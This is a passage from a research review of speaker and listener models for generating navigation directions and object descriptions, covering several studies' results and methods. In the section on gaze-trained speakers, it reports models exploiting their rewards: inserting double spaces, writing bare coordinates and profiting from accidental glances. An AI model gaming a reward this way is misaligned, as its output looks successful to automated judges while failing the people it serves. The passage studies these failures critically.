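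The main measure was normalised dynamic time warping (NDTW), which compares the follower's whole path with the intended one. It matches the points of the two paths in order, and one point may match several if the follower moved at a different pace. In its usual form for these houses, the score is

$$\text{NDTW}=100\cdot\exp\left(-\frac{D}{3n}\right)$$

where $D$ is the smallest total distance in metres between matched points, and $n$ is the number of points on the intended path. A perfect match scores 100, an average distance of one metre 72, and an average of three metres 37. The researchers also reported the success rate, which counts an attempt as successful if it ends within three metres of the goal.

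Their listener models did not score a candidate by the probability of the exact intended path, because that gives no credit for a near miss. Instead, $K$ listeners each tried to follow the candidate $M$ times in the simulator, and its score was the average similarity between their paths and the intended path $e^\star$:

$$m(u)=\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Psi(e_{kj},e^\star)$$

Here $e_{kj}$ is the path that listener $k$ took on attempt $j$, and $\Psi$ is a similarity measure such as NDTW. Suppose the exact path scores 100. One candidate instruction leads listeners along the exact path 30% of the time and otherwise to a distant room, which scores 10. Another leads them along the exact path only 10% of the time, but otherwise along a path about a metre away, which scores 72. The first candidate has the higher probability of producing the exact path, but the second ranks higher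 on average similarity, with about 75 against 37.

In one of the study's examples, the goal was beside a dining table at the foot of a staircase. The Transformer generated directions to stop at the bottom of the stairs. With a listener model, the speaker chose directions to wait by the dining table and chairs.

### The diagnosis by substitution

To find the weaker part of each speaker, Zhao and colleagues replaced one part at a time with a human substitute. In the search test, they added a human-written description to the candidates and let the speaker's own probabilities pick from the set. In the ranking test, they kept the speaker's own 11 candidates (ten samples and its usual output) and let people do the ranking. The NDTW scores were:

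| Speaker | Alone | Gain from a human-written candidate | Gain from human ranking | Score with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37.7 | +6.7 | +35.2 | 72.9 |
| LSTM | 45.3 | +1.2 | +30.9 | 76.2 |
| Transformer | 49.4 | +3.9 | +25.8 | 75.2 |

Human-written directions scored 71.0. The researchers concluded that the speakers already proposed good directions and mainly failed to recognise them.

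The small gains in the search test are weak evidence for this. A human-written candidate can help only if the speaker picks it, and the speaker ranked candidates using the same probabilities that had ranked poorly in the other test. Always choosing the human-written candidate would have raised the three scores to about 71, a gain of 22 to 33 points. The actual gains were 5% to 20% of that, so the speakers probably didn't choose the human directions most of the time. A speaker with poor candidates and poor ranking would produce the same small gains.

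The conclusion therefore depends on the human ranking, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how they obtained it. Their formula ranks candidates by how likely a person is to take the intended path, which suggests that people followed every candidate set of directions. That would require annotations for 2,475 sets (11 candidates for each of 75 routes and three speakers), but the study reports only 1,200, 75 for each of its 16 systems.

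It is also unclear whether the same walks were used to rank the candidates and to compute the final score. If so, the score partly reflects luck. Suppose each of the 11 candidates for a route leads a person to the goal 20% of the time. If one person walks each candidate, at least one of the 11 people will reach the goal on about 91% of routes, and the top-ranked candidate will look good even though it is no better than the others. A fair test would have a new person follow the chosen directions.

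The results do not rule out such an effect. Without ranking, the speakers' scores differed by almost 12 points. After human ranking, they differed by only about three, and all were higher than the score for human-written directions. Luck could produce this pattern, as could candidate sets that nearly always contain one good option. Zhao and colleagues have released the generated directions and the followers' scores, so others may be able to check.

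### What the learned listener models achieved

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the human ranking with three kinds of listener model, all of them programs that follow directions. The NDTW scores for people who followed the chosen directions were:

| Listener model | GPT-2 | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 45.3 | 49.4 |
| One VLN-BERT | 38.9 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Ten EnvDrop-CLIP | 37.8 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
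| Ten recurrent VLN-BERT | 43.4 | 56.4 | 54.2 |

The single listener made two of the three speakers worse, by 5.5 and 3.2 points, while the ensembles improved all three, by 0.1 to 11.1 points. The single listener had a different design from the ensembles, so the table alone does not show that the number of listeners caused the difference. A preliminary experiment does show this, because ten recurrent VLN-BERT listeners were significantly better than one for two speakers.

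Of the six gains from ensembles, only the largest has a $p$-value below 0.05. The two gains of about eight points from EnvDrop-CLIP have $p<0.1$, and the other three have $p$-values of at least 0.1. But results were better with ensembles in all six comparisons, so it is unlikely that the ensembles had no effect.

Success rates give a less favourable picture. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 11% in success rate, but this is the result for GPT-2, the weakest speaker. With ten recurrent VLN-BERT listeners, the results were:

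| Speaker | Success without a listener model | Success with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 36.0% (27 of 75) | 46.7% (35 of 75) |
| LSTM | 49.3% (37 of 75) | 54.7% (41 of 75) |
| Transformer | 54.7% (41 of 75) | 52.0% (39 of 75) |

Across the three speakers, successes rose from 105 to 115 out of 225, or by 4.4 percentage points. For the strongest speaker, successes fell by two, which could easily be chance, but NDTW, a measure of path similarity, rose by 4.8 points. NDTW can rise when followers stay closer to the route but still miss the goal.

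The best speaker with a listener model (57.3) scored 13.7 points below directions that people wrote (71.0), so the listener model closed 7.9 points of an original 21.6-point gap. The study describes the remaining gap to human speakers as 17.9 points, but that is the distance to the Transformer with human ranking (75.2).

These gains are much smaller than those of Fried and colleagues. People can misread an instruction in many more ways in a house than with a row of beakers, so a listener model can make more mistakes. The test may also have been too easy, because the speakers had trained on other routes through the same houses, although the 75 test routes were new. The results may not carry over to buildings that the models have never seen.

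Only one person followed each set of directions, so a poor result could reflect bad directions or a careless follower. Zhao and colleagues also point out that people can guess a path even when part of the directions is misleading. As in the 2021 study, followers' ratings did not reflect the large difference in success rates. Followers succeeded with 54.7% of the Transformer's directions and 76.0% of human directions, but rated them 3.4 and 3.6 for ease on a scale from 1 to 4. With the listener model, the Transformer's rating fell to 3.2.

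### Agreement between people and listener models

To explain why good followers of human directions make only moderate listener models, Zhao and colleagues had people and programs follow the same directions and computed the NDTW between their paths:

| Directions written by | VLN-BERT | EnvDrop-CLIP | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4 | 47.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-2 | 43.1 | 31.6 | 39.9 |
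| LSTM | 50.0 | 43.7 | 49.3 |
| Transformer | 52.1 | 41.5 | 51.9 |

Agreement was lower for every speaker, and significantly so in seven of the nine comparisons. The researchers attribute this to distribution shift.

That is plausible, but vague directions also lead people to different places. If a sentence fits two doors equally well, two people may choose different doors, and a perfect listener model would disagree with each of them part of the time. Agreement with people also poorly predicts how useful a listener model is for ranking. EnvDrop-CLIP agreed with people least, yet an ensemble of ten EnvDrop-CLIP models gave the Transformer its largest improvement.

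A year later, the same group tried a different way to use a fallible model. In *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2024), the speaker produces one set of directions, and a second model checks it for phrases that do not fit the route. In a sample of 40 sets of directions, two thirds contained at least one such phrase, and about a fifth of all phrases about objects or directions were wrong.

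The interface highlights up to three suspect phrases. A person who clicks on one sees the three most plausible corrections, such as "walk straight" for "turn right". In a test with 80 people, the highlights and corrections raised success by 13% and reduced the final distance from the goal by 29%, compared with showing the directions alone. People could also press a button to check whether they had arrived, and those with highlights made more attempts, so part of the gain came from persistence. The ranking model only has to get a good correction into the top three, because the person makes the final choice.

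### Learning from what people do

The listener models described so far learned from directions that people wrote. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) instead trains the speaker directly on people's responses to machine-written instructions, without a listener model. It uses the game CerealBar, in which a program and a person move through a landscape and collect sets of cards. The program has a full view of the landscape and plans both players' moves. It gives instructions to the person, who sees only what lies ahead and relies on them.

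After each instruction, the person answered two questions: whether they had followed every part and found it correct, and whether it was grammatical. The researchers turned each response into training examples by three rules:

1. If either answer is no, the instruction is a bad example for the intended plan.
2. If both answers are yes, the instruction is a good example for the path that the person took, even if that was not the plan.
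3. If both answers are yes and the person carried out the plan, the instruction is a good example for the plan too.

The second rule makes a misunderstanding useful. If the program was supposed to get the person to fetch the red card but wrote an instruction that led them to the blue one, the instruction is still correct for fetching the blue card.

Bad examples are harder to use. Training that pushes the probability of a bad instruction towards zero never reaches an end point, since the logarithm of the probability falls without limit, and such examples soon swamp the rest. Kojima and colleagues therefore multiplied each bad example's influence by

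$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(u)}{P_{\text{old}}(u)}$$

which compares the instruction's current probability with the one it had when the person received it. As the speaker becomes less likely to repeat the mistake, the example loses its influence.

Over 14 rounds of play and training, people carried out 27,031 instructions at a total cost of $2,895. The share of instructions that led them to complete the intended task rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. People's practice does not explain this rise, because the original speaker reached only 45.1% when the researchers brought it back in the last round. A speaker trained longer on the original data reached 49.6%. Plans involving three cards remained difficult, although success on them rose from 1.6% to 32.9%.

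As the speaker became more effective, its vocabulary shrank, its sentences got shorter, and it more often left out landmarks that people needed. The share of faulty instructions fell from 68.5% to 26.8%, but in samples of 100 faulty instructions, the number that gave too little information rose from 8 to 26. Kojima and colleagues suggest that people may make up for missing details by exploring. The training examples record that the person arrived but not how much they had to search.

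In a separate comparison, a speaker that learned from people's behaviour completed more tasks overall than one trained on the same amount of human-written instructions. One explanation is that its training examples were sentences it was likely to produce. Training a listener model on the same kind of data could reduce its distribution shift, because the data pairs machine-written instructions with what people did after reading them.

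### Helpers who know different things

Each of these studies treated the people following instructions as one population. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, gave the same written request to people with different information. In their browser game, a robot needs help with one of four tasks: driving to a goal, connecting two parts, fetching an object, or finding a room and making a repair there. Helpers are called "experts" if the game shows them reference information, such as the names of the parts, and "novices" if it doesn't, so the labels don't describe their experience.

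The study collected 446 requests from human writers and 1,302 attempts to act on them. For the 321 requests given to both expert and novice helpers, experts succeeded 76.9% of the time and novices 60.1%. The gap between the groups depended heavily on wording. When writers identified robot parts only by invented names such as "Vornak", 88.9% of experts but 7.3% of novices connected the right parts. When writers described only visible features such as colour and shape, 85.7% of experts and 68.8% of novices did. Writers knew that their helpers might not know the names, but 19 requests still used only names.

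The researchers also tested ranking with a listener model. Two selection rules each picked one human-written request for each of eight scenes, from about 40 candidates per scene. The first rule scored the task information in a request and ignored the listener. The second added a model of listener success, which had learned from attempts by experts and novices without knowing which were which. The outcomes were:

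| Selection rule | Expert success | Novice success |
|---|---|---|
| Task information only | 87.5% (7 of 8) | 25.0% (2 of 8) |
| With a listener model | 62.5% (5 of 8) | 62.5% (5 of 8) |

Novices did better with the listener model but experts did worse, and total successes rose only from nine to ten out of 16. With eight choices per rule, the figures are little more than an illustration, but they fit the argument that no single ranking can be best for listeners with different knowledge. Ekpo and colleagues did not test a listener model that is given the kind of helper who will read the request.

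In a follow-up with 70 people, three commercial language models wrote one request each for every scene:

| Writer | Expert success | Novice success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.3% | 51.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.8% | 63.5% |

Overall, experts succeeded 73.9% of the time and novices 57.5%, a gap about as large as with human writers. In every task, novices did better with the models' requests than novices in an earlier study did with human ones, but the two studies recruited people separately, so the improvement may not be due to who wrote the requests.

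### Tests of current vision-language models

Large vision-language models can write directions from photographs, but recent studies have mostly tested these directions with programs rather than people. *VTInstructor* (2026) introduces a specialised generator and tests it with a single follower program. The program reached the goal 63.3% of the time with the generator's directions, 61.6% with human ones, 48.6% with those of Qwen3.5-Plus and 21.7% with those of Claude Opus 4.6. The low figure for Claude Opus 4.6 may reflect the follower as much as the directions. In the 2021 study, programs of this kind ranked unfamiliar styles unreliably, and a general-purpose model may write in a style that the follower has not learned.

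When people take part, they usually rate directions instead of following them. *GoViG* (2025) had 21 people score directions from 1 to 6, and also ran tests with two follower programs. In *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), raters gave 640 sets of directions an average of 5.2 out of 6. They had watched a video of the route and seen it on a map, so they could judge whether the directions were accurate, but not whether someone new to the route would find the way.

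Other studies use a language model instead of a human follower. *GROKE* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to evaluate directions on map data, and *LaF-GRPO* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2025) simulates a visually impaired person to train a generator. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) still scores directions by BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, the four measures that failed to predict human success in 2021.

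Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 diagnosis on current vision-language models. The speakers in that study had between 7.5 and 124 million parameters, far fewer than today's models have, so its finding that ranking is the weak part may no longer hold. The robot study comes closest, since people acted on requests from recent models, but each model wrote only one request per scene, so there was nothing to rank. A repeat would need several candidate instructions for each route, people to rank them, and different people to follow the top-ranked ones.

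## Tests in which people identify objects from generated descriptions

Tests in which people pick out an object are cheaper to run and easier to interpret than tests in which they follow a route. They also show how many words different speakers need. A speaker can often raise its success rate by adding details, but the listener then has to read or hear them all.

### Ranking finished captions

Andreas and Klein apparently built the first image-captioning program that reasons about a listener. They tested it on a collection of 10,020 cartoon scenes with human-written captions. A judge read one description, saw two scenes and picked the one that seemed to match, so guessing would be right half the time.

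Success rose with the size of the candidate set, from 66% with one caption to 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. It did not decline with large candidate sets, as Yu and colleagues had observed. One likely reason is that the base speaker and the listener model were trained on the same simple captions, so the listener model rarely scored sentences unlike those in its training data.

To set the weight $\lambda$ between the two models, Andreas and Klein sampled ten captions for each of 100 pairs of scenes. People judged all 1,000 captions for accuracy and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Because these judgements cover every caption the speaker could have chosen, they show how it would have performed at any weight. Ranking by the listener model alone gave the highest accuracy but less fluent captions. A weight of 0.02 on the base speaker restored fluency to 4.8, the base speaker's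 own level, with little loss of accuracy. At that weight, a caption that the base speaker produces 1,000 times less often than another ranks above it only if its listener score is at least about 15% higher, for example 0.92 against 0.80.

Larger weights made the captions generic. For one pair of scenes, the speaker chose "a hamburger on the ground" at a weight of 0, "mike is holding the burger" at 0.1 and "the airplane is in the sky" at 0.2.

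The final test used 100 candidates and a weight of 0.02. It included a second baseline, a captioning network whose training favoured captions that fit the target better than other scenes. The success rates were:

| Speaker | Scenes with up to four differences | Scenes with one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base speaker | 64% | 53% |
| Captioning network with contrastive training | 69% | 58% |
| Pragmatic speaker | 81% | 68% |

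When the scenes differed by one object, people who read the base speaker's captions did only slightly better than chance, because the captions rarely mentioned that object.

Andreas and Klein also tried to avoid the search by training a network to imitate the pragmatic speaker's captions. It reached 69% on their development set, against 83% for the pragmatic speaker and 66% for the base speaker. They suggest that its randomly drawn training pairs were too easy to tell apart. White and colleagues' amortised speaker, which learned from a listener model's responses instead of example captions, later did much better, though in different games.

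### Consulting the listener model at every letter

Ranking cannot help if none of the candidates singles out the target. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, therefore applied the listener model during writing. Their captioning network writes one character at a time, which leaves about 30 options at each step, compared with about 20,000 for a network that writes whole words. If $h$ is the text so far and $c$ a possible next character, the speaker's rule is

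$$P_{S_1}(c \mid s,h)\propto P_{S_0}(c \mid s,h)\cdot P_{L_0}(s \mid c,h)^{\alpha}$$

The listener here applies Bayes' rule to the captioning network itself, as in the earlier owl example. After each character, it updates the probability of every picture and carries the result to the next step.

The test used sets of ten similar pictures, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On one collection, the new method raised success from 48.9% to 68.0%. In 66% of the cases where it succeeded and the captioning network alone failed, its caption was not among the network's 50 most probable ones, so ranking those 50 would have missed it. This is evidence that search can be a serious limitation, whereas Zhao and colleagues attributed most of their route-describing speakers' failures to ranking.

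However, the captions were tested on a held-out listener model rather than on people. This listener was a second captioning network of the same design, trained on the other half of the data. Later researchers found that the method's captions were more informative but of lower quality, with more repeated words and more words outside the vocabulary.

Cohn-Gordon and colleagues also report that their character-level model scored 68.0% and their word-level model 60.6%. Most of this difference probably comes from the search, because the character-level model kept ten partial captions at each step and the word-level model kept one. With one partial caption, the character-level model scored 61.2%.

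### Vision-language models without a listener model

Modern vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, write fluent descriptions without special training. In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify objects from such descriptions. They marked one object in each of 1,485 photographs and asked eight models to describe it so that someone else could identify it. In a second version of the task, they also asked for the shortest description that would work. People then saw the photograph without the mark and either clicked on an object or reported that none or several fitted the description.

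The next table gives people's success rates in identifying objects from the descriptions. Irrelevant words are words that did not help to find the object, and they are counted only in descriptions that identified it.

| Speaker | Overall | No other object of the same kind | Others of the same kind present | Irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 83.3% | 48.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, asked to be brief | 51.7% | 80.7% | 37.4% | 52.8% |
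| InternLM-XComposer2 | 52.2% | 81.7% | 37.6% | 92.8% |
| People, in speech | 92.2% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 9.2% |
| People, in writing | 89.3% | 91.3% | 88.3% | 7.3% |

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did best among the models, but its descriptions were too long and too vague. They worked well when the photograph contained only one object of its kind, so recognising the object was not the main difficulty. When the photograph contained others of the same kind, success fell by 35 percentage points, compared with two or three for human speakers. Asking for brief descriptions removed many useless words, but also some that the listener needed.

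People tend to identify an object by saying where it is. In simple pictures of two objects, where "left", "smaller" or "lighter" would each have identified the target, people mostly chose "left", while the models that Ma and colleagues tested tended to describe properties of the object itself.

The speaker and the listener may also see the same scene from different positions. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024), pairs of people succeeded 87.6% of the time, and every model did much worse, both as speaker and as listener.

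### Learning from thousands of games with people

Some researchers still add a listener model at the ranking stage. In *Referring Expression Generation in Visually Grounded Dialogue with Discourse-aware Comprehension Guiding*, Willemsen and Skantze (2024) ranked candidate phrases by how well they singled out a picture given the preceding conversation. People picked the right picture more often from the top-ranked phrases than from the base speaker's output. Other researchers use the listener's responses to train the speaker. *Comprehension-guided referring expressions* (2017) describes both approaches, using a comprehension model in place of people.

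Gul and Artzi (2024), in *COGEN*, combined ranking with training on games played with people. One vision-language model with 8 billion parameters played both speaker and listener in games with ten abstract shapes. It ranked several sampled descriptions by its own predictions as listener when it was the speaker, and guessed which shape a person was describing when it was the listener. The researchers first trained it on 104 games between people, then ran four rounds of play, retraining it between rounds on all the data collected so far. The experiment cost $12,980.

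They ranked descriptions by the listener score alone, because including the base speaker's probability strongly favoured short descriptions. Andreas and Klein had found it useful to give the base speaker a small weight, so the best weight evidently depends on the models and the kind of sentence.

The two roles also shared training data. When the model correctly guessed a shape, the person's description became an example for the speaker. When a person correctly followed the model's description, that description became an example for the listener. Gul and Artzi compared this system with a version of the same model that neither ranked nor shared data. Success with human listeners was:

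| System | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and shared data | 52.0% | 78.1% |
| Neither | 48.5% | 61.0% |

The difference of 3.6 percentage points in the first round came from ranking, because there was no shared data yet. The later growth of the gap cannot be due to either technique alone, because systems with only ranking or only shared data ended below the full system and about level with each other. People's practice doesn't explain the improvement either, since the original model scored only 2.6 points higher when the researchers brought it back in the last round.

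The shared descriptions should reduce the listener's distribution shift, but Gul and Artzi included only the successful ones. A failure might mean that the description was wrong, that it was ambiguous or that the person made a mistake, and training the model to match the description to whatever the person picked would be misleading. The listener was therefore trained on machine-written descriptions that worked but not on ones that failed, although a ranker needs to recognise both.

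With data sharing, the full system's wording also moved closer to that of humans, while the system that learned only from its own descriptions moved further from it. Both used fewer distinct words as training went on. The same group of workers played in all four rounds, so the experiment does not show how well newcomers would understand the final speaker.

### A listener model that predicts where people look

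A game gives the speaker one piece of feedback, success or failure, for a whole description. To get feedback on each word, Wright and Suhr used recordings of people's eye movements as they looked at a photograph and listened to a description of an object. The training data held 16,982 gaze paths for 1,799 descriptions. They matched each word with the last point the person looked at before the next word, allowing 200 milliseconds for hearing.

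They used these data to train Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model that can point to places in a picture, to predict the next point after every word. For descriptions outside the training data, the predicted path ended on the right object 84.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an earlier gaze model.

All the descriptions used to train this listener model came from people, and every recorded gaze path ended on the target. The model therefore didn't learn how people respond to a machine's wording or how their eyes move when a description fails. Wright and Suhr found that its predictions were more accurate for short descriptions, although short descriptions may also be easier to follow.

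A second copy of Molmo-7B served as the speaker. It described a marked object, the gaze model predicted a path, and the training algorithm rewarded each word by one of four rules:

- Final hit: every word earns 1 if the gaze ends on the target.
- Any hit: every word earns 1 if the gaze touches the target at any point.
- First hit: only the words up to the moment when the gaze first touches the target earn 1, together with the marker that ends the description.
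- Approach: each word earns the fraction of the initial distance by which it moves the gaze closer.

If $d(g_t)$ is the distance from the gaze to the target after word $t$, the approach reward is

$$r_t=\frac{d(g_{t-1})-d(g_t)}{d(g_0)}$$

Suppose the gaze starts 200 pixels from the target, and after each word of "man in pink shirt" the distance is 120, 120, 20 and 0 pixels. The rewards for the four words are then 0.4, 0, 0.5 and 0.1. They sum to 1, and the sum would stay the same if ten more words followed while the gaze didn't move. But the algorithm credits each word only with its own reward, so those ten words would receive no credit.

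For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained other speakers with an ordinary listener, the unmodified Molmo-7B. This listener pointed either once, after the full description, or after every word, so that the same rules could apply. Training penalized all the speakers for departing from the original model. Without this penalty, descriptions shrank to one or two tokens in one test.

### Success and length with human listeners

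A synthetic voice read the descriptions aloud, and three people per description clicked on the object they thought it meant. There were 800 pictures from four test sets. Wright and Suhr put the number of participants at 586 in one place and 633 in another. The results were:

| Listener in training | Reward | Success | Words | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
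| Gaze | Any hit | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze | Final hit | 77.7% | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaze | Approach | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gaze | First hit | 73.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary | Success of a single guess | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary | Any hit | 85.0% | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Ordinary | Approach | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary | First hit | 66.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Human-written descriptions | – | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

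In the paper's abstract, the rise in success to 80.0% and the fall in length to 4.0 words come from different speakers. The speaker that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words, while the 4.0-word speaker succeeded about as often as the original model.

Most of the rise to 80.0% comes from one of the four test sets, which shows objects other than people. The success rate there went from 65.5% to 77.3%, while in the other three it rose by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Gaze training helped little on the test set with several similar objects in each picture, which is the closest to the situations in which GPT-4o failed. The any-hit speaker reached 65.8% on it, against 62.8% for the original model. Human-written descriptions reached 84.8%.

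The ordinary listener led to the highest success but also to longer descriptions. Many of the extra words came too late to matter. With the speaker that reached 86.0%, people clicked before the voice had finished in 41% of trials, compared with 5% for human-written descriptions. Some words could not have helped anyone, as when one speaker explained that a bowl of sauce stood out because of a red box around it, a mark that only the speaker could see.

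The gaze-trained approach speaker described the same bowl as "Bottom-left", and a person wrote "bowl on bottom left". Only this speaker relied mainly on position, as people do. In a check of 50 pictures, it averaged 3.3 unnecessary words per description, compared with 13.4 for the original model, but more of its descriptions were ambiguous.

### Choosing a speaker with a machine judge

Wright and Suhr used their held-out listener, Qwen2.5-VL, to develop their systems before paying people to listen. Their combined measure of success and length is the distance from human performance:

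$$d=\sqrt{\max\!\left(0,\frac{A_H-A}{A_H-A_0}\right)^2+\max\!\left(0,\frac{L-L_H}{L_0-L_H}\right)^2}$$

$A$ and $L$ are the speaker's success rate and average description length, $A_H$ and $L_H$ are those of human-written descriptions, and $A_0$ and $L_0$ are those of the original model. Human-written descriptions score 0 and the original model scores 1.41. A speaker gets no credit for writing shorter descriptions than people do.

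| Speaker | Success, people | Success, Qwen | Distance, people | Distance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.2% | 45.7% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Gaze, any hit | 80.0% | 51.8% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Gaze, first hit | 73.3% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary, single guess | 86.0% | 61.9% | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary, approach | 73.9% | 52.1% | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary, first hit | 66.8% | 46.2% | 1.49 | 0.99 |

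The disagreement between Qwen and people is largest for the ordinary first-hit speaker, whose distance is 0.99 when judged by Qwen and 1.49 when judged by people. Qwen found the target about as often with this speaker's two-word descriptions as with the original model's long ones, but people found it 8.4 percentage points less often with the two-word descriptions.

Part of the difference between 0.99 and 1.49 comes from the formula. Qwen's success rate was 43 points lower with the original model's descriptions than with human-written ones, whereas the gap for people was 17 points. Losing one point of success therefore adds about two and a half times as much to the accuracy term when people are the judges. The raw success rates are a safer comparison. Qwen succeeded more often with all eight trained speakers than with the original model, but people succeeded less often with three of them than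 with the original model, and all three gave short descriptions.

On success alone, Qwen put 27 of the 36 pairs of machine speakers in the same order as people did, and it correctly identified the best speaker. But a developer who relied on its combined score, which also counted length, would have chosen the gaze-trained first-hit speaker, which people understood less often than the model from which its training started.

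Wright and Suhr traced some of the failures to what the rewards allowed:

- The first-hit rule pays for an accidental glance. With the gaze-trained first-hit speaker, the simulated gaze stayed on the target after touching it only 37% of the time.
- The ordinary approach speaker put double spaces into 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word, which garbled the synthetic speech. The extra tokens may have given the simulated listener more chances to point at the target.
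- The ordinary first-hit speaker occasionally wrote bare coordinates, which Molmo can interpret and a person cannot.

A text-only test with another model can easily miss such faults. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) had already warned of this kind of semantic drift.

Ma and colleagues found similar problems with a different judge, CogVLM-Grounding. It agreed with people on whether a model's description identified the object 69% of the time on average, or 66% without one speaker whose descriptions almost always failed with both CogVLM-Grounding and people. For spoken human descriptions, agreement was 65%, but two judges with the same success rates who answered independently would agree 62% of the time, so CogVLM-Grounding's results were little help in predicting which of these descriptions people would find difficult. CogVLM-Grounding was also one of the speakers in the study,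 and it located objects from its own descriptions more often than people did (33% against 27%). It located objects from GPT-4o's descriptions less often than people did (41% against 60%).

Better judges may not have these weaknesses, but each new judge still needs to be compared with people. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution Tasks?* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models still struggle even with descriptions of colour patches when the right reading depends on the other patches. Researchers can reasonably use a machine judge to discard poor speakers early, but they need human listeners for the final choice, especially if the remaining speakers' descriptions differ in length or style.

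### What a listener model should reward

Rewarding only final success does not penalize long descriptions. The simplest correction is a penalty for each word. When Wright and Suhr tried this with the ordinary listener, the average length fell from 19.7 words to 9.5, while Qwen's success rate barely changed (61.1% instead of 61.9%). The gaze-trained any-hit speaker had a similar average length in this test, 8.9 words, but reached only 51.8% success. The study did not test the length-penalized speaker with people, so it leaves open whether eye-movement data improves on a length penalty enough to justify using it.

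Fine-tuning the original model on about 88 human-written descriptions was another strong alternative. Qwen identified the correct object 60.3% of the time from the resulting descriptions, which averaged 3.3 words, and further training with gaze rewards made the result worse. These descriptions were again tested only with Qwen, not with people. The gaze rewards also did not transfer reliably to two other vision-language models, where the approach reward lowered success with Qwen from 28.3% to 20.5% and from 31.8% to 29.4%. Wright and Suhr had not tuned the training for those models.

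A redundant word such as "blue" can shorten the listener's visual search. Gaze can capture this benefit, but a word count cannot, and a penalty for length would discourage the word. In the test with people, the gaze-trained final-hit speaker used four fewer words than the original model, but people took just as long to find the target. A reward for speed should therefore depend on when the listener settles on the right object. The first-hit rule instead rewards the first time the gaze lands on that object, and the any-hit rule does not require the gaze to stay there.

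How much speed is worth depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a wrong choice costs the listener $F$ extra seconds, and treat the average time to the target, $T$, as the time every attempt takes. With success rate $A$, the expected cost is

$$T+(1-A)\,F$$

Among the machine speakers, the two-word ordinary first-hit speaker is best when the penalty for a mistake is less than about 13 seconds. Between 13 and 35 seconds, the four-word gaze-trained approach speaker is best. Above 35 seconds, the 18-word speaker that learned from the ordinary listener's single guesses is best. The gaze-trained any-hit speaker, which came closest to human performance by the combined distance, is never the best on this calculation. Someone asking for a book on a shelf can easily try again, but a technician who needs to know which cable to cut would do better with the longest of the three descriptions.

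## Tests of language models as listeners and as speakers

A large language model prompted to act as the listener was trained on far more varied language than the small listener models in earlier sections, which each learned from a single collection of captions or routes. But if the same model also generates the candidate utterances, ranking them helps only if the model identifies good utterances more reliably than it generates them.

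### Judging and producing the same sentences

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models in two roles on the same items. As speakers, the models produced an answer or a missing word. As "listeners", they judged whether a given answer or sentence was right. There were three tasks:

- False presuppositions, in German: a question such as "How old is the current king of France?" assumes something untrue, and a good speaker rejects the assumption. The judge sees the question, the false assumption and a model's answer, and decides whether the answer accepts the assumption, rejects it or is unclear. The speakers' answers came from two earlier studies of political questions, in which people had labelled them, so this task covers only three models.
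- Antipresuppositions, in German: "the sun" is better than "a sun", because "a" suggests that there are several. The speaker chooses between two words ("the" or "a", "both" or "all"), and the judge decides whether a finished sentence is appropriate.
- Deduction, in English: the speaker supplies a colour that makes a conclusion follow from some premises, and the judge decides whether a complete conclusion follows.

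The table gives the percentage of correct responses for six of the models, with judging first and producing second:

| Model | False presuppositions (scenarios) | False presuppositions (claims) | Antipresuppositions | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 / 2 | 38 / 10 | 96 / 60 | 56 / 48 |
| LLaMA-8B | 44 / 16 | 43 / 21 | 32 / 45 | 51 / 3 |
| GPT-4o | 78 / 84 | 63 / 38 | 92 / 67 | 47 / 50 |
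| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 99 / 97 | 41 / 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 82 / 100 | 5 / 32 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 86 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models judge much better than they produce. The antipresuppositions are the fairest test of this, because guessing between two options succeeds half the time in both roles. Ten of the 14 models did better as judges. The four exceptions include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which always chose the right word but misjudged 18% and 14% of the sentences. The gap between judging and producing was clearest when the right word was "the". Many models tended to write "a", perhaps because the preceding sentence contained it, but judged it wrong in a finished sentence.

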